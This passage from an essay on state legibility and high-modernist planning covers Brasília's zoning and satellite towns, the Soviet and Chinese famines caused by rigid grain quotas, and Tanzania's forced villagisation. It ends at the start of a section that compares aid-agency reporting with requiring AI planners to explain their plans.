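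The separation of functions in Brasília's plan applied high modernism to city planning. The idea came from the international congresses of modern architects, known by their French initials CIAM, and above all from the Swiss-French architect Le Corbusier, who wanted planners to give housing, work, recreation and traffic each a separate place.

### Visual order and working order

The American writer Jane Jacobs attacked this doctrine in *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961), published a year after Brasília's inauguration. She argued that a district works when it serves several main purposes, so that different people use its streets at different hours. Office workers fill a restaurant at noon and residents fill it in the evening, supporting a business that neither group could keep open alone. The steady foot traffic also keeps the street safe, because somebody is nearly always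 watching. In the financial district of lower Manhattan, where some 400,000 people worked and almost nobody lived, restaurants and shops had to make their money during a frantic lunch hour, and the streets were deserted at night. Jacobs thought a district needed short blocks, buildings of different ages and a dense population as well as mixed uses.

A planner therefore cannot judge a district by how tidy it looks. Jacobs compared a working city to the inside of an aeroplane engine or the city desk of a newspaper, which seem chaotic to anyone who doesn't know what the parts are doing. Her best example was Boston's North End, which a planner told her was the worst slum in the city. It was a slum by the standards of his textbooks because it was crowded and mixed homes with workshops. Yet his figures showed 8.8 deaths a year per thousand people there, compared with 11.2 for Boston as a whole.

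The North End's share of children was about average for the city, so its low death rate does not seem to come from an unusually young population. The planner had figures showing that the district's death rate was below the city's average, which should not have been the case if the district were as bad as his theory implied. Jacobs's claim about mixed uses rests mainly on close observation of American neighbourhoods, and Brasília offered a test of it on a much larger scale.

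### What Holston found

The anthropologist James Holston did fieldwork in Brasília in the early 1980s and published the results in *The Modernist City* (1989). He observed that buildings in older Brazilian towns stand side by side, and their fronts enclose streets and squares where people meet. Costa's buildings stand apart in open parkland, so the space between them is not enclosed and gives people little reason to stop. Newcomers found the city cold and complained that it had no street corners. They coined the word *brasilite*, roughly "Brasília-itis", for the effect of a daily life without crowds and chance conversation.

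Some residents altered the design. Costa had designed the neighbourhood shops to face the tree belts, where people would approach on foot, with deliveries and parking at the back. Holston found that shopkeepers in the first shopping strips to open moved their entrances to the road side, where customers actually arrived, and so rebuilt something like the shopping street the plan had abolished. Richer families left the superblocks for detached houses across the lake. The jury had criticised Costa for leaving the lake's peninsulas without housing.

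Holston relied on interviews and observation and did not measure how common these feelings were. Many of the people he interviewed had also been uprooted from Rio and might have missed its streets in any new town. The altered shopfronts are better evidence than the complaints, because the shopkeepers paid for the changes.

Costa saw another sign of this at the bus station in 1987. He had imagined the central platform as refined and cosmopolitan. Instead he found crowds of commuters from the outlying towns who put off going home to stay and drink and talk, while the shopping centre kept open until midnight. He said they were right and he had been wrong. The platform is the part of his plan that combines transport, shops and entertainment, so Jacobs would have predicted its liveliness.

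### The towns outside the plan

Those commuters lived outside the city he had drawn because its builders had never had a secure place in it. Tens of thousands of labourers came to the site in the late 1950s. According to Holston, the government kept the new flats largely for civil servants and expected the builders to leave when the work was finished. Novacap let traders put up wooden buildings in a settlement called the Free City, on the understanding that it would clear them by the inauguration in April 1960. The residents organised and won permanent status for the settlement in 1961. Novacap had founded Taguatinga, the first satellite town, in 1958, after migrants occupied land and refused to leave. In 1971 the district government moved about 80,000 people from squatter settlements to Ceilândia. The town was more than 20 kilometres from the centre and took its name from the initials of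 the campaign to eradicate these "invasions".

The federal district had about 140,000 people at the 1960 census and about 540,000 by 1970, already more than the limit set for the competition. Scott reports that by 1980 three-quarters of the population lived in settlements the planners had never anticipated, while the planned city held less than half the people it was meant for. The district had 2.8 million inhabitants at the 2022 census. A 2021 household survey by its planning company, Codeplan, put the planned core at roughly 225,000, or about one resident in thirteen, and Ceilândia alone at about 350,000. Officials laid out many of the other towns, so "unplanned" here means outside Costa's plan.

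### Life in the core

The core is a good place to live for people who can afford it. Household incomes there are several times those in Ceilândia, and schools, parks and much of the district's employment are close by. Flats in the superblocks are expensive, which suggests that many people want them. But the prices are imperfect evidence that people like the design, because buyers are also paying for a short commute and planning controls limit supply. UNESCO added Brasília to its World Heritage list in 1987, only 27 years after the city's inauguration.

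Architects disagree about the city's coldness. In Freitas (2007), *A invenção*, a newspaper supplement for the fiftieth anniversary of the jury's decision, Glauco Campelo, who worked on Niemeyer's team, counts the superblocks and open views among Costa's great successes but wants the rigid zoning re-examined. Matheus Gorovitz, a professor of architecture, accepts that residents have failed to fit into the city and partly blames their untrained eye. That defence would excuse almost any design, because it attributes dislike of a place to the people who dislike it.

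The harm was also much milder than in Scott's worst cases. Kubitschek governed a democracy, and the builders of the Free City could organise and win. On Scott's account, a high-modernist scheme under those conditions should produce disappointment and some injustice but no catastrophe, which is roughly what happened.

### Simplicity, doctrine or exclusion

Tavares was able to examine 19 of the 26 competition entries. All 19, including those with long regional studies, organised the city around two main axes and separated its functions. In a later article, *Concurso para o Plano Piloto de Brasília, 1927-1957* (Tavares, 2024), he again finds common features among 25 recovered projects, despite their variety. A jury that preferred long reports would probably still have chosen a zoned city with wide roads. The missing street corners therefore owe more to the doctrine the competitors shared than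 to the brevity of the winning plan.

The doctrine still left planners some choice. The Roberto brothers' plan divided the capital into seven units of 72,000 people, each with its own government department, so that most residents could walk to work. The brothers wanted to avoid a single large centre because they expected it to cause traffic jams and separate homes from workplaces. They also refused to put the university on a separate campus. On these points their plan was closer to Jacobs's ideas than Costa's plan was. But it was also far more controlling, and nobody can say whether people would have liked living in it.

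The satellite towns have a different origin. The organisers set the limit of 500,000, and even if Costa's city had filled up as intended, more than two million of today's residents would live somewhere else. Costa asked Novacap to provide decent, cheap housing within the plan for the entire population and to prevent shanty towns. The state did not do this because of a decision about who was entitled to a flat, which a more detailed drawing would not have changed.

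Simplicity may still have made that decision easier to miss. Costa gave the housing of poorer residents a few sentences and no numbers, and the jury didn't ask for any. Carlos Cascaldi, João Vilanova Artigas and their colleagues were the only finalists to stress housing for the city's builders. Henrique Mindlin and Giancarlo Palanti left room for growth beyond 500,000 people because they foresaw that dormitory towns would put people too far from their work. Both teams shared the fifth prize. But Mindlin and Palanti submitted only seven boards and a report slightly shorter than Costa's, so a brief plan could still deal with the problem. Judges who must choose one whole entry also can't easily ask for Costa's layout with another team's provision for growth. Ribeiro's joint team might have produced something close to that combination.

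## Grain quotas in the Soviet Union and China

Peasants in the Soviet Union in 1932 and in China in 1959 had far less room to adapt than the shopkeepers in Brasília who disliked Costa's plan and could move their doors to the other side of the building. Their governments decided how much grain each district owed, banned private trade in food and restricted travel, so a village had to live on what the collectors left. Between 5 and 10.8 million people died in the Soviet famine, and between 16.5 and 45 million in China's. For China, economists have estimated how many of the deaths came from the simple rule that set the grain demands, which makes this one of the few cases with a numerical estimate of the harm from imposed legibility.

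### Collective farms and the famine of 1932–33

Stalin's government began forcing peasants into collective farms in late 1929. Peasants gave up their land, livestock and tools, and by the summer of 1932 more than 60% of Soviet rural households belonged to these farms. The harvest went into a common granary, where the state took its share. The economic historian Naumenko points out in *Stalin's Famine* that one granary is easier to search than a hundred households. The government could therefore take nearly everything beyond what people needed to live on, which left peasants little reason to grow more. Many slaughtered their animals, or neglected them once the farm owned them, and the number of horses, which did most of the heavy field work, fell by 42% between 1929 and 1932.

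Scott considers collective farms useful to the state but a failure at farming. In a passage that DeLong quotes, he writes that the collective farm "served well enough" as a way for the state to decide what peasants planted, set their real wages and take their grain.

Historians disagree about how much of the Soviet famine to blame on the weather. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, who wrote the best-known economic study, thought Ukraine suffered most because it was a major grain region and had bad weather. *The Political Economy of Famine* (Naumenko, 2021) found that the weather of 1931 and 1932 should have given Ukraine a roughly average harvest. It estimates that weather explains at most 8.1% of the excess deaths in Ukraine and collectivisation up to 52%. Among districts with similar soil, past output and weather, the more collectivised ones had higher death rates.

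The Soviet harvest of 1932 was poor but large enough to prevent mass starvation. Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, reconstructed grain output from formerly secret planning documents because officials had inflated the published figures. Ukraine's harvest fell from 16.8 million tonnes in 1931 to 9.1 million in 1932. The state cut its procurements from 7.3 million tonnes to 4.2 million, but the harvest fell by a larger proportion, so the state's share rose from 43% to 46%. Rural Ukrainians kept about 0.5 kilograms of grain per person per day, while official guidelines put their needs at 0.78. If all the grain had stayed in Ukraine, there would have been 0.79 kilograms per person per day for the whole population, urban and rural. The other republics grew enough to feed themselves.

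The same study found that the state treated ethnic Ukrainians worse than other peasants. Among provinces with similar harvests, those with more Ukrainians lost more of their grain and had more deaths. The pattern for deaths also holds outside Ukraine, but no such pattern appears in the famine of 1892. The study estimates that famine deaths across Russia, Ukraine and Belarus would have been 77% lower if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as others. About half of this effect came through grain collection. These figures are indirect, because nobody recorded deaths by ethnicity, and they overlap with Naumenko's 52%, because officials also collectivised Ukrainian districts more intensively.

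The Soviet famine is therefore a poor test of what a simple rule does by itself. Stalin blamed the missing grain on sabotage, and in January 1933 Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to stop hungry peasants from leaving. Markevich and colleagues discuss, as speculation, the hypothesis that Moscow could not tell which peasants would resist and used ethnicity as a crude marker, which would be a particularly ugly form of legibility.

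### Hunger where the most grain grew

China's system for collecting grain followed the Soviet model. By the end of the 1950s the government had collectivised farming, closed the grain markets and banned private stores of grain. Peasants ate in communal kitchens and could not legally move to a district with more food. Each year around November, officials collected grain from communal depots to feed the cities, export and hold in reserve. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise rapidly, which moved millions of farm workers into steelmaking and other industry. The harvest of 1959 was poor, and deaths peaked in the spring of 1960.

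In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) calculated that the countryside kept enough of the 1959 harvest for 2,329 calories per person per day. They used official figures for 19 provinces, which statisticians had corrected after Mao's death. They estimated that the population needed 1,871 calories per person per day for heavy labour and healthy child development, and 804 to stay alive. The lower figure is rough, but food supplies were above even the higher one. Millions could therefore starve only if the grain was very unevenly spread among rural areas. This makes the usual explanation, that the harvest fell and the state then took too much of what remained, incomplete.

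During China's famine, death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per head. A province that produced twice as much grain as another with the same population had about 10% more deaths. In ordinary years there was no clear relationship. When harvests fail in a market economy, by contrast, people usually die where food is scarcest, because they cannot afford to buy it from elsewhere.

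Falsified statistics could have produced this result if officials in the worst-hit provinces had also exaggerated their harvests the most. Meng and colleagues therefore estimated each province's harvest from its rainfall, temperature, soil, land area and rural population, based on how these factors related to output in years outside the Great Leap. The pattern remained in these estimates. They also used the 1990 census, which officials during the famine could not have falsified, to count the survivors born in each year in 511 rural counties. Counties with good growing conditions had unusually few survivors born in the famine years, even compared with other counties in the same province.

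### A quota based on old harvests

Meng and colleagues propose an explanation that starts with how Beijing calculated the grain each district owed. The government aimed to take everything a district grew beyond what its people needed for food and seed. Officials set the quota at the beginning of the year, months before the harvest, and had to forecast the harvest from past ones. Checking a harvest often took more than a year, so in practice the forecast relied on figures at least two years old. A committee of about seven people in Beijing made nearly all the decisions for a country with poor roads and, in most villages, no telephone. When harvests failed in some regions in 1954, the government sent relief, but not in proportion to the losses.

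Hayek thought planners could never collect this kind of dispersed, current knowledge. The delays then got worse because the purges of 1957 removed many of the statisticians who prepared forecasts and Mao cut the committee's meetings from twice a week to six times a year.

The rule was rigid for a sensible reason. Local leaders had often reported too little grain, to keep some for their villages or themselves, and had sometimes reported too much, to win promotion. If the quota depended on the current year's report, they could gain from either lie. Basing it on audited past harvests gave them less reason to lie about the current one, so a state that relied on local officials for information could reasonably prefer the older figures.

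Meng and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented country, simplified here. Two regions, the Plain and the Hills, have equal populations, and each needs 100 tonnes of grain to feed its people. The Plain normally grows 300 tonnes and the Hills 150. The government sets quotas that leave each region 125 tonnes in a normal year, a reasonable margin of safety, and send the other 200 to the city. Then the harvest falls by 10% in both regions, and the quotas stay the same.

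| Tonnes of grain | Plain | Hills |
|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 300 | 150 |
| Quota | 175 | 25 |
| Left in a normal year | 125 | 125 |
| Harvest after a 10% fall | 270 | 135 |
| Left after the same quota | 95 | 110 |

The Plain is now short of food and the Hills are not, although the Plain has just grown twice as much. Ten per cent of a large harvest is a large amount, and under a fixed quota all of it comes out of what the growers keep:

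grain left = grain left in a normal year − (percentage fall × normal harvest)

Both regions have a margin of 25 tonnes, which is gone if the harvest falls by 8.3% in the Plain or 16.7% in the Hills. Nobody could notice this difference in a normal year, because both regions keep the same amount of grain.

The two regions also still have enough food, since they hold 205 tonnes and need 200. If the government moved 5 tonnes of the Plain's quota to the Hills, everyone could eat and the city would still receive its full 200 tonnes. A quota set as a percentage of the actual harvest would also work. Each region would keep 112.5 tonnes, and the city would share the loss by receiving 180. But for either remedy, officials would need to know this year's harvest in time, and they would have to rely on the reports that the fixed quota was meant to make unnecessary.

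The example matches the Chinese data in the most important respect. Productive provinces generally lost more grain per head than poor ones during the famine, but still produced more. So Beijing still expected large surpluses from the provinces that lost the most food.

### How many deaths the rule explains

To turn this into a share of deaths, Meng and colleagues estimated how far each province's harvest fell short of what the government expected. They estimated the expected harvest by taking the harvest from two years earlier and assuming that it had since grown at the average rate of the three years before that. They called the expected harvest minus the actual harvest the production gap, measured in kilograms per person. They then sorted the provinces' records for 1954 to 1964 into nine bands by gap size and estimated the death rate in each.

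The last step was to compare two predictions, one using the actual gaps and one assuming that every gap was zero. They differed by 42.6% of the excess deaths in 1959–61. This share fell to 32.4% after adjusting for how zealously each province had pursued the Great Leap, and rose to 43.2% after also adjusting for changes that affected all provinces in a given year. Even if we apply the lowest of these shares to the lowest estimate of the death toll, the rule accounts for more than 5 million deaths.

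The evidence that larger gaps caused more deaths is less consistent than these percentages suggest. In the simplest version of the model, a province with no towns would have 13.6 deaths per thousand people with a gap close to zero, 12.6 with a gap of 10 to 30 kilograms, 16.3 with a gap of 30 to 50 kilograms, and 14.3 with a gap above 70. The peak estimate is also very imprecise. Deaths do rise with the gap on average, but not as steadily as one would expect if the gap were the main thing that determined who starved. Meng and colleagues call the calculation crude.

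The grain figures are more regular. During the famine, each extra kilogram of gap reduced the grain left to villagers by about 0.7 kilograms, compared with about 0.5 in other years. If the quotas had been completely rigid, the loss should have been close to a full kilogram. Some of the difference may come from errors in the data, but it also suggests that officials adjusted somewhat, and that they adjusted less during the famine, when it mattered most.

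The study's result also excludes Sichuan, the most populous province, because there are no death figures for it for 1958 and 1959. The study compares what happened with what would have happened under a government that knew every province's harvest as soon as it came in. No government could have managed this in 1959, so the 32 to 43% measures the harm from not knowing, which is probably more than any workable quota system would have prevented. The figure also combines two kinds of harm, since a government that does not know that a harvest is bad will both take too much grain and send relief too late.

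### False reports, zeal and exports

Chinese local officials certainly lied about harvests. In June 1958 a commune in Henan province announced a wheat yield equivalent to about 15 tonnes per hectare. Others beat the record within days, and by September a claimed rice yield in Guangdong had reached about 450 tonnes per hectare, or 45 kilograms per square metre. People called these claims "grain sputniks", after the Soviet satellite. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) lists how much 22 provinces exaggerated their total harvests that year. Shandong reported about four times what it had grown, and Sichuan reported twice as much. Jilin exaggerated the least, by 13%.

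Leaders in Beijing seem to have believed much of this. Mao worried about what to do with the surplus grain and proposed planting less. The area sown fell by more than 9% in 1959. His proposal is hard to explain if he knew the harvest was failing, because even a ruler who did not care about peasants would have wanted the grain.

For further evidence, Fan and colleagues compared how Beijing and provincial officials used the grain they controlled. Beijing decided how much to move between provinces. Provincial officials decided how much of the collected grain to sell back to hungry villages, and Beijing largely could not see those sales. By 1959 at the latest, provincial officials were selling more grain back where the famine was worse, but Beijing did not systematically favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961. The relief that began early that year was effective. Deaths fell from more than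 10 million in 1960 to about 2 million, even though villages had kept less food per head from the latest harvest than in any of the previous years.

Some accurate information about the famine reached leaders in Beijing, and they rejected it. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, raised the possibility of famine at a leaders' meeting in July 1959. His colleagues ignored the warning when they set that year's collections, partly because many of them thought any shortfall must come from slack enforcement. It is therefore doubtful that Beijing would have sent help if it had known about the famine, as the method assumes. The natural reading of the results, that provincial officials knew and Beijing did not, depends on this assumption.

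False reports and fixed quotas are hard to separate as causes. Meng and colleagues accept that exaggeration would have raised the quotas, but argue that a flexible system would have corrected them after the harvest. That is true only if someone could find out the real harvest. A flexible quota based on Shandong's 1958 report would have been far worse than a rigid one based on its real 1956 harvest. The government's basic problem was a lack of timely information it could trust, which neither kind of quota solved.

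Pressure from above also contributed to the false reports. From 1958 Beijing gave most counties a grain yield target based on their location, and all the targets were unrealistically high. *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2022) compares counties on either side of the boundaries between zones with different targets, and finds that the targets led to excessive grain collection and famine. The comparison is useful because counties close to the same boundary should have had much the same weather and soil. The finding also means that a second crude rule, one target for a whole zone, contributed to the excessive collection and famine.

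Political zeal, the most familiar explanation for the famine, poorly explains where people died. Meng and colleagues measured zeal in five ways, including how many people ate in communal dining halls, how much steel production grew and how many people the purges of 1957 had removed. Productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous than others. When the researchers included both factors in the same comparison, a province's grain output predicted famine deaths much better than its zeal did. An earlier study by James Kung and Shuo Chen attributed about 16% of the deaths to radical provincial leaders, which would be consistent with both explanations.

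But comparisons between provinces cannot measure the effect of the central government's zeal, because that zeal affected every province at once. According to the figures for the 19 provinces, Beijing took 15% of the harvest in 1957, 19% in 1958 and 24% in 1959. If it had kept to 15% in 1959, villagers would have had about 11 million tonnes more grain, or 28 kilograms each. Some of the increase could have come from the rule itself, since officials projected past growth into the future. Still, a quota that merely failed to adjust would have stayed level, and the state collected about a tenth more grain in 1959 while the harvest was falling.

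Exports help explain why Beijing wanted so much grain. China's net grain exports reached 4.16 million tonnes in 1959, the highest of the 1950s and 1960s, and were still 2.66 million in 1960. These exports were a small part of the harvest, but by Meng and colleagues' calorie figures, those of 1959 could have fed about 22 million people for a year at the higher level of need. In *The Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Kasahara and Li (2017) used county records to test how exports affected the famine. Counties specialised in different crops, so a rise in exports of one crop put more pressure on some counties than on others. Kasahara and Li found that excessive exports made the famine worse.

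These explanations are largely compatible. Exports, ambition and false reports help explain why the government took so much grain in total, while quotas based on old harvests explain why the burden fell on the provinces that grew the most. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, Markevich and colleagues found that deaths had no reliable relationship with grain output once they allowed for the share of Ukrainians in each province. Ethnicity made little difference in China. The same method of collection can therefore harm different groups, depending on whom the government distrusts.

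After the famine, China's government went on setting quotas in much the same way but took far less of the harvest, about 10% by 1965 and between 6% and 19% over the next two decades. It also imported grain to help feed the cities. Output per head fell by 5 to 10% several times without another famine, although it never again fell by 15% as it had in 1959. In the example of the Plain and the Hills, the lower quotas are like leaving each region 150 tonnes instead of 125. The Plain could then survive a fall of 16.7%, twice as large as before, even if officials in the capital knew no more about its harvest. But the city would receive 150 tonnes in a normal year instead of 200.

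## Planned villages in Tanzania

Julius Nyerere, who led Tanzania until 1985, wanted villages so that the state could provide schools, clinics, clean water and tractors, whereas Stalin had wanted them so that the state could take grain. At the 1967 census, Tanzania had about 12 million people spread over nearly a million square kilometres, and almost 95% lived in the countryside, mostly in scattered hamlets. A school needs enough children within walking distance, and a tractor serving scattered plots spends much of the day on the road. Nyerere called his programme *ujamaa*, Swahili for "familyhood". People would move together into villages, farm shared land by modern methods and spend the surplus on services.

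Nyerere also had political aims. *State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2025) describes a new state with more than 120 ethnic groups and little common history. In the villages, elected councils would replace the traditional chiefs, and children would learn to think of themselves as Tanzanians. Nyerere had already made his party, the Tanganyika African National Union (TANU), the only legal one.

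At first Nyerere was in no hurry, and he allowed ten or twenty years for the work in an essay quoted in *The Political Economy of Agricultural Development in Kenya and Tanzania* (Johnston, 1989). In the same essay, he warned that people on a communal project may do only as much as the laziest member.

### From invitation to compulsion

Farmers themselves founded some of the earliest villages, such as those of the Ruvuma Development Association, which grew out of efforts in the early 1960s. Others existed mostly in name, with signposts that local officials put up overnight to show their superiors that ujamaa was spreading. A third group formed because the government offered services or equipment, often a tractor. But peasants soon noticed that the promised services were slow to arrive, and most stayed where they were.

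Accounts differ on when the government moved from persuasion to compulsion. Carlitz and colleagues date mandatory villagisation from the end of 1969, when the government made 1976 the target year and gave district officials no other guidelines. Lal (2014), in *Self reliance and the state*, puts the change in 1973. That November, TANU decided that all peasants should be in villages within three years, and the large operations followed.

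Makamu and Kazianga (2017), in *Land Reform, Property Rights and Private Investment*, report that officials burned houses and removed roofs, doors and windows so that nobody could go back. Trucks carried families and their belongings to the new site, often at short notice. African Arguments' *Tanzania* (2020), an article of recollections, quotes Lesira Samburi, a Maasai leader from the northern district of Simanjiro, whose community lost its homesteads to fire. The Maasai there had no radios, and he says they did not know why it was happening.

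Estimates of how many people moved vary widely. Makamu and Kazianga give 11 million in about two years and 13 million in all. Johnston writes that half the total population moved within two years, which would be roughly 7 million. Scott's figure is at least 5 million. The highest number probably counts everyone who lived in a registered village, since that population was also about 13 million at the start of 1977. Some of these people had not moved. In the Rufiji river delta, officials created villages by drawing boundaries around people where they already lived, according to Briggs (1979) in *Villagisation and the 1974–6 Economic Crisis in Tanzania*.

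Peasants usually moved no more than 8 kilometres, and in most places they did not resist violently. The government soon gave up on collective farming, the part of the plan that peasants liked least. Lofchie (1978), in *Agrarian Crisis and Economic Liberalisation in Tanzania*, reports that systematic efforts to introduce it had stopped by 1975. By 1979 about 90% of peasants lived in the new settlements, but most families still farmed for themselves, and communal plots supplied only 5% of farm output.

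### Fields out of reach

The new villages followed much the same pattern. Each household received two acres for a house and garden, and these plots surrounded a fifty-acre service area for the school, dispensary and water supply. The farm blocks lay outside the ring of plots, and the authorities assigned each block a crop. The layout showed officials where people lived and what they were supposed to grow, but not whether the soil in a block suited its crop.

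Philip Raikes, a researcher on Tanzanian farming whose later work Johnston summarises, found that some villages were badly placed for soil and water, and that some main fields were far away or exposed to vermin. He thought that farmers everywhere, not only in these villages, lost time walking, overworked the land nearest the village, and had to go further for firewood and drinking water. A family that moved 8 kilometres and kept its old field would have walked 16 kilometres a day to work it, and could no longer chase animals off the crop at night as it had when it lived beside the field.

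Scott treats this as a destruction of mētis, and for some people it was. Herders like the Maasai rely on knowing where to find grass and water across a large area in each season, and this knowledge is of little use to someone who has to stay in one place. The description fits farmers less well. After moving a few kilometres, they still knew the climate, the crops and probably most of the local soils. Many must have known where the good land was but been unable to live near it. The harm came partly from lost knowledge, but also from rules and distances that stopped people from using what they knew.

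After the move, officials also required peasants to farm a minimum acreage, weed under their cashew trees and grow cassava, and they fined or imprisoned people who disobeyed. One civil servant blamed the peasants' problems on "their traditional outlook and unwillingness to accept change".

The record of the 1960s contradicts him. African smallholders grew nearly all of Tanzania's coffee and cotton, and the output of both crops roughly doubled between 1960–62 and 1966–68. In Geita district, cotton production rose by 60% in three years, helped by varieties bred at a nearby research station to resist pests and disease. These farmers adopted new methods quickly when they were profitable. Raikes argued that coercion hides mistakes, because officials who have already decided that peasants are obstinate will take any objection to a bad order as further proof. This interpretation seemed natural to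 methodical officials, but it deprived them of complaints that might have led them to move a badly placed village.

### The food shortage of 1973–75

Tanzania ran short of food in the same years it resettled its peasants, and historians have argued about the connection ever since. Net imports of maize, rice and wheat rose from 13,000 tons in 1966/67 to nearly 450,000 tons in 1973/74, or about 30 kilograms per person, then fell to about 270,000 tons in 1974/75 and 190,000 in 1975/76. The government bought grain abroad during the shortage, whereas China had exported grain in 1959, and Tanzania did not suffer a famine on the Soviet or Chinese scale.

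The timing suggests that resettlement was not the main cause of the peak in imports. TANU made its decision in November 1973, partway through the year of highest imports. Some regions had started earlier, but most of the compulsory moves came after the decision, and imports fell while officials were moving the largest numbers of people. This evidence is not conclusive, because a country short of foreign currency may import less than it needs. But a drought in 1973–74 certainly contributed to the peak, and official purchases of food crops had been falling since 1970/71.

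Those purchases are a poor guide to the harvest, because farmers who disliked the official price could sell illegally. One estimate is that about 75% of marketed maize and 80% of marketed rice went through this parallel market between the 1970s and 1984. Raikes wrote that nobody knew the level or trend of food production per head with any certainty. The state could count the grain that reached its depots, but a fall in that amount could result from either a poor harvest or a low official price.

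Export crops are easier to count. Johnston gives production for several periods, each an average of two years:

| Thousand tons a year | Late 1960s | Early 1970s | Late 1970s | Mid-1980s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 46 | 49 | 51 | 50 |
| Cotton | 75 | 71 | 65 | 47 |
| Cashew nuts | 79 | 122 | 82 | 38 |
| Sisal | 223 | 169 | 105 | 46 |

Coffee output held steady, and the government had exempted the densely settled coffee land on Mount Kilimanjaro from resettlement. Cashew output fell by a third between the early and late 1970s, as one would expect if families had moved away from their trees. But sisal output fell by even more. Sisal was mainly a plantation crop, so moving smallholders into villages can explain little of its decline, and something else was also hurting export farming.

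Much of it was due to pricing. State marketing agencies took large margins and the currency was overvalued, so the real prices paid to growers kept falling. In 1976 the government abolished the cooperative unions, which left the National Milling Corporation to buy grain directly from a huge number of scattered producers. The corporation also paid a single price for maize across the country. This was simple and looked fair, but it subsidised maize from the remote Southern Highlands and lowered the price for farmers closer to Dar es Salaam, the largest city and main market. These price distortions were also a cost of legibility, though they had nothing to do with where people lived.

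The Tanzanian government blamed outside events, above all the oil price rises of 1973 and 1979, bad weather and the war with Uganda. These did serious damage, but most of the fall in export volumes came between 1974 and 1977, before Tanzania's export prices fell seriously relative to its import prices. Johnston concludes that the government's policies would have caused a crisis even without external shocks. Raikes (1979), in a comment on Lofchie's article, thought few people would still deny that farm policy had contributed to the shortfall of 1974–75.

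In both statements, "policy" includes much more than resettlement, and neither gives a separate figure for the effect of resettlement. A World Bank report notes that the government tried to enforce villagisation around the same time as it abolished cooperatives and local government and rushed to provide universal primary education. Johnston also notes that Tanzania's dismal farm performance in the 1970s and 1980s was fairly similar to that of most countries in sub-Saharan Africa, few of which had moved their peasants into planned villages. Resettlement very probably reduced food output for a time, but the evidence does not show by how much.

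### More schooling, lower consumption

Economists have had more success studying the long-run effects, because they can compare districts that moved different shares of their people into villages. Osafo-Kwaako (2013), in *Essays in Economic History and Development*, combined records from the 1970s with later censuses and household surveys to compare districts within the same region. In the short run, people in heavily villagised districts had more years of schooling, and more of them finished primary school and could read. Those districts now have more of some public goods, and their residents take part in more community activities. But household consumption per person is significantly lower, and residents consider their officials less honest. Silwal (2023), in *Three essays on agriculture and economic development in Tanzania*, also found that households in districts heavily exposed to villagisation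 do worse on various measures today.

On these results, Nyerere delivered some of the services he promised but not the prosperity that was supposed to pay for them. Osafo-Kwaako offers preliminary evidence that a lack of economic diversification may partly explain the low consumption.

However, the districts already differed before villagisation, and Carlitz and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that its extent may not have varied at random between them. If it went further in places where more children were already in school, for example, some of the apparent gain in schooling would have existed before the villages. Some of the areas that officials left alone already grew valuable cash crops, which could make the loss in consumption look larger than it was. Comparing districts within a region removes only part of such differences.

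Osafo-Kwaako tried to address the problem with instrumental variables, which are factors that affected how many people officials resettled but should not have affected later outcomes in any other way. He used droughts in the 1970s, which made it easier to move peasants, and the ethnic and linguistic diversity of each district. Both could have affected later outcomes directly, because a drought can make families poorer by killing their cattle, and diversity may affect trade and public services.

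Villagisation also varied little between districts. By 1978 an average of 95% of a district's rural population lived in registered villages, and the lowest figure was 52%. Comparing districts therefore shows the effect of somewhat more villagisation, but it is much weaker evidence of how Tanzania would have fared with none.

Makamu and Kazianga compared individual villages instead, using surveys of farm plots from 2008, 2010 and 2012. Landholders in villages created by the operation were about 10 percentage points more likely to be able to sell their land or borrow against it than those in other nearby villages. Access to credit was 4 points higher, and women's land rights were nearly 4 points higher. Clan heads had allocated land under customary law, whereas the new villages gave plots to households and admitted every adult to the village assembly. Farm yields did not differ substantially.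 The method cannot rule out that the two groups of villages differed in other ways from the start, but the finding on women agrees with *Engendering Villagization*, a study of women's recollections in the southern region of Lindi, which describes lasting benefits of forced resettlement that still tie these women politically to Nyerere's party.

### A more loyal population

Carlitz and colleagues, who include Osafo-Kwaako, studied whether the villages turned people into Tanzanians. The government had nationalised the schools, made Swahili the language of teaching and introduced a subject called Political Education. Only children of primary school age in those years received both the new lessons and the new villages, so the researchers could compare them with people slightly older or younger:

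effect = (exposed generation − other generations, in more villagised districts) − (exposed generation − other generations, in less villagised districts)

This calculation removes permanent differences between districts and differences between generations that all districts shared. It isolates the effect of combining the lessons with the villages, provided that the generations would otherwise have differed by the same amount everywhere. One weakness is that the surveys record where people live now, not where they grew up, although the researchers calculate that selective migration is unlikely to explain much of the result.

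About two decades after the policy ended, the exposed generation identified more strongly with the nation than with their ethnic group. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations for each additional 8 percentage points of the rural population in registered villages. Men of that generation were also 6 points more likely to marry outside their ethnic group. Trust between ethnic groups in general hardly changed.

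The same people had more respect for state authority, trusted the state media more, approved more of one-party rule and demanded less democratic accountability. Osafo-Kwaako's thesis had found greater rejection of one-party rule in heavily villagised districts. Both results can be right, because the thesis left out the generation that attended the new villages' schools. People who were only moved seem to have become more sceptical of the party, while those who were also taught by it became more loyal and less inclined to hold it to account.

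## Aid agencies and civil services that must justify their work to headquarters

When Tanzanian officials put up signposts overnight to show their superiors that ujamaa was spreading, they were making their own work legible. Staff in most large organisations do something similar, because they plan and act in places their managers seldom see and must account for the results in a form their managers can read and check. Requiring AI planners to make their plans comprehensible would put them in much the same position, so these organisations are the closest human parallel. The evidence is also better than for planned villages, because researchers have compared thousands of projects and run several field experiments. Tight reporting seems to harm work that is hard to measure, especially in unstable places, but auditors also prevent a good deal of theft.

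### What field staff know and cannot report

In *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, a study of foreign aid agencies, Honig (2018) imagines a project, run with a country's ministry of youth, that teaches job skills to young people. A year in, the minister falls out of favour with the prime minister, and his successor will probably sideline anything associated with him. A well-informed aid worker might anticipate this, consult the minister less and add career civil servants to the project's steering committee. But she might be relying on a few conversations and a hunch, which nobody at headquarters could verify. Economists call such knowledge soft information, and Honig cites Scott's mētis as a related idea.

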